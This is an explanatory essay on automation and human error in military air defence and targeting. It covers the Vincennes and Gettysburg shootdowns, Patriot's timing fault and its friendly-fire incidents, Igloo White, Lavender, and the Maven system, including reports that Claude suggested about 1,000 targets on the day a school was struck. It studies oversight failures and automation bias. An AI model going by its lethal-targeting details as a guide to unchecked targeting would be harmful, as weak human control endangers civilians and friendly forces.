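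The tapes support part of this story. During the minute after 9:52, one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's report that day gave 445, about 60 knots too fast. But Aegis dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, so no later than about 9:53:45. Rogers began hearing reports of a descent around then. A mistaken track number could have started the belief in a descent, but it doesn't easily explain why the coordinator kept repeating it until launch.

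Fogarty suggested a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two on his display. He was reporting about once a mile, so the distances would have run 11, 10, 9. If someone took these for thousands of feet, the aircraft would seem to lose 1,000 feet each mile, which is the rate of descent he reportedly gave.

Some of the testimony probably comes from what sailors saw after the shootdown. Several of them remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which appears in the ship's data about 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreckage was falling. The ship did not record the internal circuit that carried the coordinator's reports, so no tape shows exactly what he said or when.

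### Stress, software or the captain

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed an explanation, "scenario fulfillment", that the official report made famous. They argued that people under stress who are convinced of a story unconsciously reject or distort evidence that does not fit it. Once the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, he expected an attack and reported one. This explains why he could contradict his own screen, and why others accepted his report during a gunfight. But it does not explain where the false identification came from, or why the ship had no routine for checking such a report.

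Rogers had recently weakened that check by moving his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced one as anti-air warfare coordinator. The trusted officer also had to radio reports to Less. The console in front of him showed the aircraft climbing, but he told Rogers it was diving without looking at the screen. He told investigators, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". This was almost the reverse of automation bias, since he trusted his shipmates over a machine that was right.

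Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a dive mattered. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not changed the decision, because Rogers heard it only 20 to 30 seconds before he turned the key and already had permission to fire. Both views are guesses about what Rogers would have done if someone had told him the aircraft was climbing.

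Ding looks further back, to the design of Aegis in the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its manufacturer, RCA, had served on warships in the Vietnam War and argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but his managers refused. He recalls that the Navy's review of the software requirements was a single meeting of a few hours. Three weeks after the shootdown, congressional auditors reported that the later tests of Aegis had been unrealistic. Crews could often guess when a test attack would come and from which direction, and the tests did not include heavy airliner traffic.

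Crowe's recommendations support Ding on the displays. After he and Carlucci tried a replica of the system, he proposed showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A better display might well have prevented the false report of a dive. It would have helped less with the false F-14 code, but Fogarty's proposal to make the IFF panel follow the selected aircraft would have addressed that directly. The displays also don't explain why the Vincennes, a cruiser built to defend against missiles, was chasing gunboats beneath an air route.

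Naval critics put most of the blame on Rogers for creating that situation. Cox writes that the *Vincennes* had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because of its technology and partly because of how aggressively Rogers handled it. Rogers had repeatedly asked Less for a more active role. That morning he took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station. A superior ordered him back, but he turned round again when the helicopter crew reported gunfire. Cox thinks the Iranians fired a short burst, probably as a warning. Rogers entered Iranian waters against standing orders, and Less allowed him to open fire without knowing this.

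If Rogers had stayed away, his crew would have had more time and probably no reason to connect the aircraft with a battle. But his aggressiveness does not explain why sailors misread an IFF panel, and he held his fire at 20 miles. He also had reason to believe what his officers told him.

The crew of the *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft and heard the same report that it was an F-14. Two of its sailors judged it to be an airliner, and its captain, Commander David Carlson, decided it was no threat. He had weaker equipment than Rogers, but he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards him. The comparison suggests that the situation on the *Vincennes* contributed more to the mistake than its displays did.

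According to Cox, Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave Rogers a better picture. Carlson did rely too much on the machine, though he was on another ship. Aegis had the better data, but he could not know what the people using it had concluded.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. The Navy disciplined nobody, and Carlucci withdrew a letter of censure that one officer had received, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Carlucci also promised to change the displays and to introduce psychological tests for Aegis operators.

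### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships there with drones and missiles, and the *Gettysburg* was escorting the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The crew mistook two fighters returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The two airmen in the first fighter ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second fighter narrowly missed.

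The mistake was in one way easier to make than the one in 1988, because fighters preparing to land on a carrier do descend towards the ships at a moderate speed, much as a cruise missile might. But it should also have been easier to avoid, because these aircraft belonged to the cruiser's own group. They carried encrypted IFF, and the carrier's staff knew when they were due back. The *Vincennes* crew had no comparable way to confirm that an Iranian airliner was harmless.

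The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, reported problems with the *Gettysburg*'s IFF and with the network through which ships combine their radar data, so the crew lacked some of the evidence that would normally have protected the fighters. But it did not treat the shootdown as an equipment failure. It found that the captain had lost track of what was happening around the ship and that the people in his combat information centre did not help him recover. Investigators also criticised how little the cruiser had trained with the rest of the group and its crew's failure to challenge a mistaken decision forcefully enough.

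The captain of the *Gettysburg*, like Rogers on the *Vincennes*, ordered the launch while relying on a team that had misunderstood the situation, but the Navy judged the two captains differently. In 1988 Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had used. The *Gettysburg* investigators considered all the information available to the captain and concluded that his decision was wrong. Rogers would have been harder to defend by that stricter test, because a console within his adviser's reach showed that the aircraft was climbing.

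## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

On the *Vincennes*, a sailor misreported the airliner's height, which the computers had recorded correctly. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, the mistake was made by the computer controlling a battery of Patriots, the US Army's mobile air-defence missiles. It failed to track an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which struck an American barracks. The Scud killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and no Patriot was fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

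During the invasion of Iraq twelve years later, Patriot batteries made the opposite error. Twice they reported an enemy missile that did not exist and shot down a friendly aircraft, killing three airmen in total. The Army had come to trust Patriot more between the two wars, despite its failure at Dhahran.

### The clock at Dhahran

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, traced the fault to the way the computer handled time in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). After the radar detected something that moved like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be when the radar next looked. It then processed only the echoes from that region, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirmed the Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer discarded the Scud's echo and the battery had no target.

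Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could store only 24 binary digits. It cut off the rest, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tick. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours:

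- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Accumulated error: 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = about 0.34 seconds
- Distance a Scud covers in that time at 1,676 metres per second: about 575 metres

The figure of 0.3433 seconds in the auditors' table agrees, but the 687 metres does not. Their text puts the Scud's speed at 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, while 687 ÷ 0.3433 is about 2,000 metres per second, so the table must be based on a higher speed.

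The battery would have lost the missile at either speed. Israeli measurements had shown the gate shifting by 20% after 8 hours, and the Army's Patriot office said the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%, after about 20 hours. At that rate, the gate would shift by 250% after 100 hours.

The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that the timing error did not cancel out because programmers had put a more exact conversion into some parts of the software and left the old one in others. The computer needed only the short time between two radar looks, so if both readings had used the old conversion, they would have been slow by almost the same amount and the error would have nearly disappeared. Instead, the computer compared an accurate time with an inaccurate one.

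### A correction that arrived a day late

The Army had designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, where a battery would stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries guarded fixed sites, and some crews left them running for days.

Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders decided against this because they feared a recorder might shut the system down, so the Army depended on Israel to notice the problem. The Israeli data reached the Patriot office on 11 February, and the office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long. The Scud hit the barracks on 25 February, and the new software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport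 in wartime.

Crews could have avoided the failure without the new software by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, but nobody had told them to. The Patriot office could have worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli figures with one multiplication, but it did not, because its officials assumed that no crew would run a battery for that long. *Machine Failing* treats the case as a product of the distance between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers. That seems right, since the Patriot office knew that running time mattered but not how long crews were running their batteries, and the crews didn't know that it mattered.

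### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator to authorize firing, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless someone stops it. Hawley, who had worked on Patriot studies since the late 1970s, asked an engineer at the main contractor where the rules for automatic mode came from. The engineer said the designers had adapted them from Safeguard, a system the United States operated briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles.

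Once Safeguard's operators had given permission, its computer would have controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was a reasonable choice. Safeguard would have fired only in a nuclear war, at the edge of space, when a mistaken shot would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Its computer is much more likely to misidentify something there, and a mistaken shot can kill the people aboard.

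Hawley calls the automatic rules "brittle", meaning that they worked on clear cases but not on unusual or ambiguous ones. They also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it. He thinks the designers included the automatic mode because Safeguard had made it available and it might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. When the first units received Patriot in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use that mode.

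From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to take part in every step. In 1991 crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Scuds.

Nobody is sure how many Iraqi Scuds the Patriots hit in the 1991 Gulf War. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) recounts that the Army first claimed 45 interceptions out of 47, then lowered its estimate to 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. Israel's armed forces put the figure at 2%. Slate also writes that Congress's auditors found a success rate of 9%, but that counted only the engagements with the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead, so the rest included unproven successes as well as failures. Hits were hard to recognise because the Scuds tended to break up on their own as they fell. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance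 in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the dispute between the Army and its critics eight years after the war.

Whatever the true rate, Hawley saw the Army come home from the war "very full of itself". Anecdotal reports described automatic mode nearly causing friendly fire, but no aircraft had been lost, and units kept using it. According to the Army's later board of inquiry, the Patriot community came to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The failure at Dhahran did little to discourage this attitude, perhaps because it looked like a single fault that the Army had already repaired.

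In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the air-defence branch against relying on automatic mode. He says his arguments had no effect. The Army then cut training for Patriot operators and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

### The Tornado

In 2003, the job of Patriot batteries was to stop ballistic missiles, and they had no orders to shoot at aircraft. Nine missiles threatened the areas that the batteries were defending, and the batteries engaged all nine. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. These missiles were in some ways easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight.

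Batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. Early on 23 March, two British Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery's IFF interrogation got no reply. A Patriot missile destroyed the aircraft and killed both men aboard. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

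The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The Patriot computer recognised a hostile missile by its flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Programmers had based its description of an anti-radiation missile on the many types around the world, which made the description so broad that a Tornado descending towards an airfield fitted it. The inquiry thought a much narrower description, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been better.

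The rule that produced the symbol already took the missing reply into account, so a crew might easily have counted the missing reply twice by treating it and the symbol as separate warnings.

The Tornado's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, had worked on the ground before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the flight. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the inquiry ruled out that he had turned the set off. The inquiry's best explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Crews had a procedure for flying without IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

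The battery could also have interrogated the Tornado in Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this among the causes, though a power failure that disabled Mode 4 might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The battery lacked the codes partly because it was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew spoke to battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the air traffic, which might have made it easy to recognise a Tornado flying home on a published route. The planners who wrote that route had not taken the Patriots' positions into account.

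Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the first label to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may cover different intervals, but the British inquiry's estimate is the best supported because it had witness statements and the Tornado's flight recorder.

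The published accounts also leave it unclear whether an operator ordered this launch or the system fired in automatic mode. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the use of automatic mode. In either case, someone could have prevented the shot. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew had learned to fire early and to trust the system, and their training had not covered false alarms.

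The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports its conclusion that the Tornado's IFF failure had caused the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules. The investigation found no negligence. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

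### Pilots who feared the batteries

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 50 kilometres south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other battery had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery was preparing to launch and that the pilot averted disaster by firing first, but a radar lock does not prove that the battery would have launched. The Defense Science Board wrote that the battery was believed to be an enemy one, which would mean that people in the air, rather than on the ground, misidentified the target.

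Other pilots knew that Patriots were tracking them. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth's account of allied crews who manoeuvred hard, released chaff (strips that confuse radar) and called radar aircraft to have a Patriot break its lock. UPI (2003) reports that a Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns.

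### "Bring your launchers to ready"

White died on 2 April, when a Patriot hit his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. By then, commanders had told crews to put their launchers on standby, because after the loss of the Tornado they wanted a second look before any launch. The computers stayed in automatic mode and could still initiate an engagement, but no launcher was ready to fire.

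According to Hawley, the system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" so that the batteries would be prepared if he decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the launchers' standby status kept them from firing. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired from it. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries' setting or forgot it under pressure.

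The missile was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the last part of the flight. It flew towards the place where the ballistic missile should have been. The only object its seeker found was White's aircraft, which happened to be nearby.

Central Command's summary gives a different account, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. The two batteries and the command post grew "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

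The two accounts conflict on what the radars had detected and what the command post ordered. Central Command did not explain how operators could mistake a fighter for a much faster ballistic missile. If they were instead responding to a false track, there was no such mistake to explain. Hawley also studied the Army's classified reports. But he gave this version in 2017, and in his 2007 report he wrote, as Central Command had, that the F/A-18 was misclassified as a ballistic missile.

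In both accounts, a safeguard did not work as its users expected. If Central Command is right, the second battery's report looked like confirmation but repeated the first battery's mistake. If Hawley is right, the standby order did put a person back into the decision, but the control that person understood as "prepare" made the equipment fire. Hawley's account also allows for a false confirmation, because interference can affect several radars at once.

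### Two in eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, 9 against ballistic missiles and 2 against friendly aircraft. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), another article by Hawley, gives this as a friendly-fire rate of 18%. The arithmetic is right, but 11 engagements are too few to reliably estimate how often Patriot would make such mistakes in another war. The rate would have been 10% with one fewer incident and 25% with one more. If the 11 engagements were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 2% to 52%.

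The total also combines two labels with different records. Batteries fired ten times at targets they had labelled ballistic missiles, and the label was correct nine times. The only time a battery fired at a target labelled an "anti-radiation missile", it hit the Tornado. A single case cannot establish an error rate, but the war produced no example of the broad rule working.

Mistakes were extremely rare relative to the number of flights. Patriots shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one for every 20,500. But the Defense Science Board estimated that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even one fatal error per million observations would be enough to cause a few shootdowns. As in the example of the imaginary battery, friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each missile.

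A pilot planning a flight would want to know the one in 20,500 figure, while an officer deciding whether to let a battery fire based on its own classification of a target would care more about the 18%.

### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board found three weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF, the system for identifying friendly aircraft, had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the will and money to fix it. Air-defence systems also shared much less information than commanders assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third weakness was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more control and proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft.

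Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory began its own study in 2004, after the head of the air-defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team concluded that the crews had relied too much on the automation, but traced this to decisions other people had made years earlier. According to Hawley, earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes mislabelled tracks. Developers kept looking for a technical fix, and the warnings were never incorporated into training or tactics. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and did not test whether they could.

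He also criticizes his own profession. For about 20 years, specialists in human performance had assessed Patriot mainly by checking its controls and displays and giving operators questionnaires. They kept using these methods after the operator's job had changed from working the system to supervising it.

The Army's board of inquiry reached a similar view of training, which it said relied on "rote drills". It thought the system was too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. After the board finished, one of its technical specialists read Hawley's 1992 paper and told him it had predicted everything that happened.

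Hawley had an obvious interest in being proved right, and a general warning about automation is easier to get right than a prediction of a particular failure. Later tests are better evidence for his view. In 2006 the Army tested a larger command team and new Patriot software, which it had written partly to correct the faults of 2003. Simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent", and many of the operators' earlier problems came back.

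These findings do not mean that an operator should approve every shot. The nine ballistic missiles left crews very little time to respond, and if many missiles came at once, crews who checked each one could be overwhelmed. Hawley accepts a high level of automation for that case and warns that crews can trust it too little as well as too much. He objects that Patriot's operators could not easily combine that level of automation against ballistic missiles with a more cautious approach when the target might be an aircraft.

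### The recommended reprimand

The Army's board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It argued that he had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement, which a Patriot crew can do by aborting the missile in flight. The Navy later judged the captain of the *Gettysburg* by the same standard.

Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had also encouraged them to believe the system was reliable. He also doubted that the launch crew ever knew they had hit an aircraft. If the track showed a ballistic missile and several posts agreed, the director had only seconds to work out that all of them were wrong.

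The public evidence does not settle the matter, because it doesn't include what was on the director's screen after the launch. Part of the disagreement is that the board asked whether the director could have stopped the missile, while Hawley asked whether it was reasonable to expect him to. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown in combat over Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

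### What changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in war, barred them from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile would often have landed before permission arrived, so the rule effectively put Patriot out of action. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

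The Army replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, an operator has to consent explicitly to each engagement, as its users expect. The Army also increased supervision of firing decisions, added situations like those of 2003 to its training, and taught operators to check why the computer had given a track its label.

The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every British crew check their IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers alter the Tornado's IFF set so that any failure would trigger a cockpit warning. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations.

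Longer and harder training was more difficult to obtain. Hawley's team and the air-defence school ran a demonstration in which expert instructors took crews from an operational unit through difficult cases and gave them feedback. It went well, and units could afterwards acquire the extra training equipment. But there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important than the equipment, according to Armed Forces Journal. The same article quotes the Pentagon's head of operational testing, who said after a later test that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

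Hawley thought the most important change by 2017 was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Crews still made errors like those of 2003 when a test departed from its script.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control as a firing decision that someone has reasoned about, rather than one that follows the computer's recommendation by default. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Pentagon had required positive human control for roughly 20 years without clearly defining it, and that officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console. Under the 2006 definition, a battery with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic regardless of the mode it is set to.

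The United States and its allies have since replaced Mode 4 with a newer encrypted IFF, Mode 5. The Army has also begun to introduce a command network that combines data from many radars, which should make it less likely that a crew will have to judge a track alone, as the one in Kuwait did. At the end of September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A week later, Tucker (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command would have earlier work to build on.

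## What happened when computers began to propose targets?

A Patriot computer labels objects that are already in the air near its battery. Other military computers search for targets that may be far away and pose no immediate threat. The United States first used such computers on a large scale against trucks in Laos, in the Igloo White programme, which ran from 1968 to 1973.

### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

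North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. The trucks drove mostly at night and under trees, where pilots could seldom see them. Igloo White found them by their noise and vibration:

1. Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors beside the roads. Some hung in the trees and listened, while others stuck in the ground and picked up vibration.
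2. The sensors radioed their readings to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to a base at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.
3. Computers there compared the signals with a stored map of the roads and estimated each convoy's speed and direction.
4. Analysts judged whether the pattern looked like trucks, and controllers gave aircrews a place and time to attack.

Suppose three sensors stand 300 metres apart along a road and report one after another at 60-second intervals. Whatever set them off is moving at 5 metres per second, so it should reach a point 3 kilometres past the last sensor in 10 minutes. This calculation, like those made by the gun directors of 1944, assumes that the target keeps its speed. If the target is a truck convoy and the drivers stop for five minutes, the lead truck will still be 1,500 metres short of that point when bombs timed for its arrival fall.

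Some Phantom crews flew to the coordinates by radio navigation, and the aircraft's computer released the bombs on targets the crews never saw. Crews of gunships, which were cargo aircraft with cannon firing from one side, used the reports mainly to decide where to search.

Thunder, animals and passing aircraft also set off the sensors. Analysts removed many of these false alarms by comparing several sensors in a row, because thunder does not move along a road at the speed of a truck. This check worked less well against people who knew what the analysts were looking for. The historian Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), writes that the North Vietnamese played recordings of truck noise and hung up bags of urine to trigger sensors that detected people by smell, and American aircraft then bombed empty jungle.

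The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71. The CIA routinely discounted such claims by about three-quarters, which would leave about 5,000. Senate staff who visited Laos in 1971 reported that the previous year's claims exceeded the American embassy's estimate of the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam.

As with the U-boat captains' torpedo claims, much of this error was probably honest. Gunship crews saw their shells hit in the dark and counted a truck destroyed, but reconnaissance aircraft often found no wreck there in the morning. Airmen joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" that came out before dawn. The North Vietnamese towed away and repaired damaged trucks, so a missing wreck did not prove that the shells had missed. After the Air Force fired at parked trucks in a 1971 test, it tightened its definition of a destroyed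 truck.

Edwards puts the programme's cost at nearly $1 billion a year. The programme destroyed many trucks and probably forced North Vietnam to send more supplies than it needed in the South. But in the spring of 1972 it still had enough there for an offensive with tanks and heavy artillery. The sensors had worked better at the besieged Marine base of Khe Sanh in early 1968, where the defenders used them to aim artillery at troops gathering nearby and could soon tell whether the expected attack came.

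### From data to a list

Targeting software now follows a similar sequence with many more kinds of data. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes systems that combine intelligence, nominate targets and rank them, and increasingly use generative AI to reason about all of it. The details are secret and differ between armies, but in outline:

1. **Combining:** The software gathers satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted signals and older records, and works out which of them concern the same place or person.
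2. **Scoring:** A program compares each object or person with examples that people have labelled. It may mark a shape in a picture as "launcher, 0.8".
3. **Listing:** The software drops anything below a threshold and ranks the rest, for instance by importance or by which weapons can reach it.
4. **Approval:** People examine the proposals, and a commander decides which to attack.

A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of being right only if someone has checked many such scores against the truth. Whoever sets the threshold decides how long the list is, and faces the same trade-off as with the imaginary battery's detector.

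Many entries come from databases that analysts filled years ago rather than from new detections. The software may add a location, a photograph and a priority to the old label without checking whether that label is correct. A wrong label can then pass through all four steps, with much more information attached to it by the end.

### Lavender

The Israeli army's Lavender system proposed people as targets, rather than vehicles or buildings. Most of what the public knows about it comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a chat group with a known militant, or often changing phones, could raise the score.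 Early in the war that began in October 2023, they said, its list of proposed targets contained as many as 37,000 people.

The officers said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after colleagues checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If the sample was 300, sampling error alone could put the true error rate between about 7% and 13%. A larger doubt is what the checkers counted as correct, since they presumably had to rely on the army's own intelligence, some of which Lavender had also used. An error rate of 10% on 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. That figure doesn't measure how many people were killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and its strikes also killed relatives and neighbours of people it had identified correctly.

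One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone. Keating repeats the magazine's finding that officers often served as a "rubber stamp".

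The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions. Outsiders cannot verify either account, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not published its review times or rejection rates. The dispute is also partly about wording, since a database that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants could fit both descriptions.

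### Maven and the school in Minab

The American Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone video. It now combines more than 150 sources of data, and officers use it to choose targets and to plan and coordinate operations. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the budget. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to showing it on a map, so we cannot tell from the figure how many of the targets came from the software.

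On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. Many other news reports repeat the same interviews, so they add little independent confirmation.

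The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 walls separated it from the compound. A commercial satellite picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and wrote a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database was designed in the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times without correcting its label.

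Someone had labeled the school a naval base years earlier, so the error did not originate in Maven. Staff at Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, entered the site into Maven with the other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Anthropic's language model Claude was running inside Maven at the time, and The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. No published source shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

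The officials nevertheless blamed over-reliance on AI as one cause among several. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the inquiry could not explain why. Palantir told reporters that it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in them, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its contracts also said the government was mainly responsible for the data. If the officials are right, some staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound, though Maven may have had no function for giving such a warning. That would be an error of omission like the one aboard the *Royal Majesty*.

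The rush to strike made the error harder to catch. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, since such a review was routine but not mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

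The Decoder mentions another check, target vetting, in which staff test the intelligence behind a target. It is also optional, and reporters could not establish whether CENTCOM used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Maven project, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Some of the military's target records were already 10 or 20 years old in Syria in the mid-2010s, before Maven. A staff working without AI could have put the same school on its list, though it would probably have listed fewer targets and spent more time on each. The software was therefore at most a contributor to the strike, because it let the staff work faster and because people wrongly expected it to check the targets.

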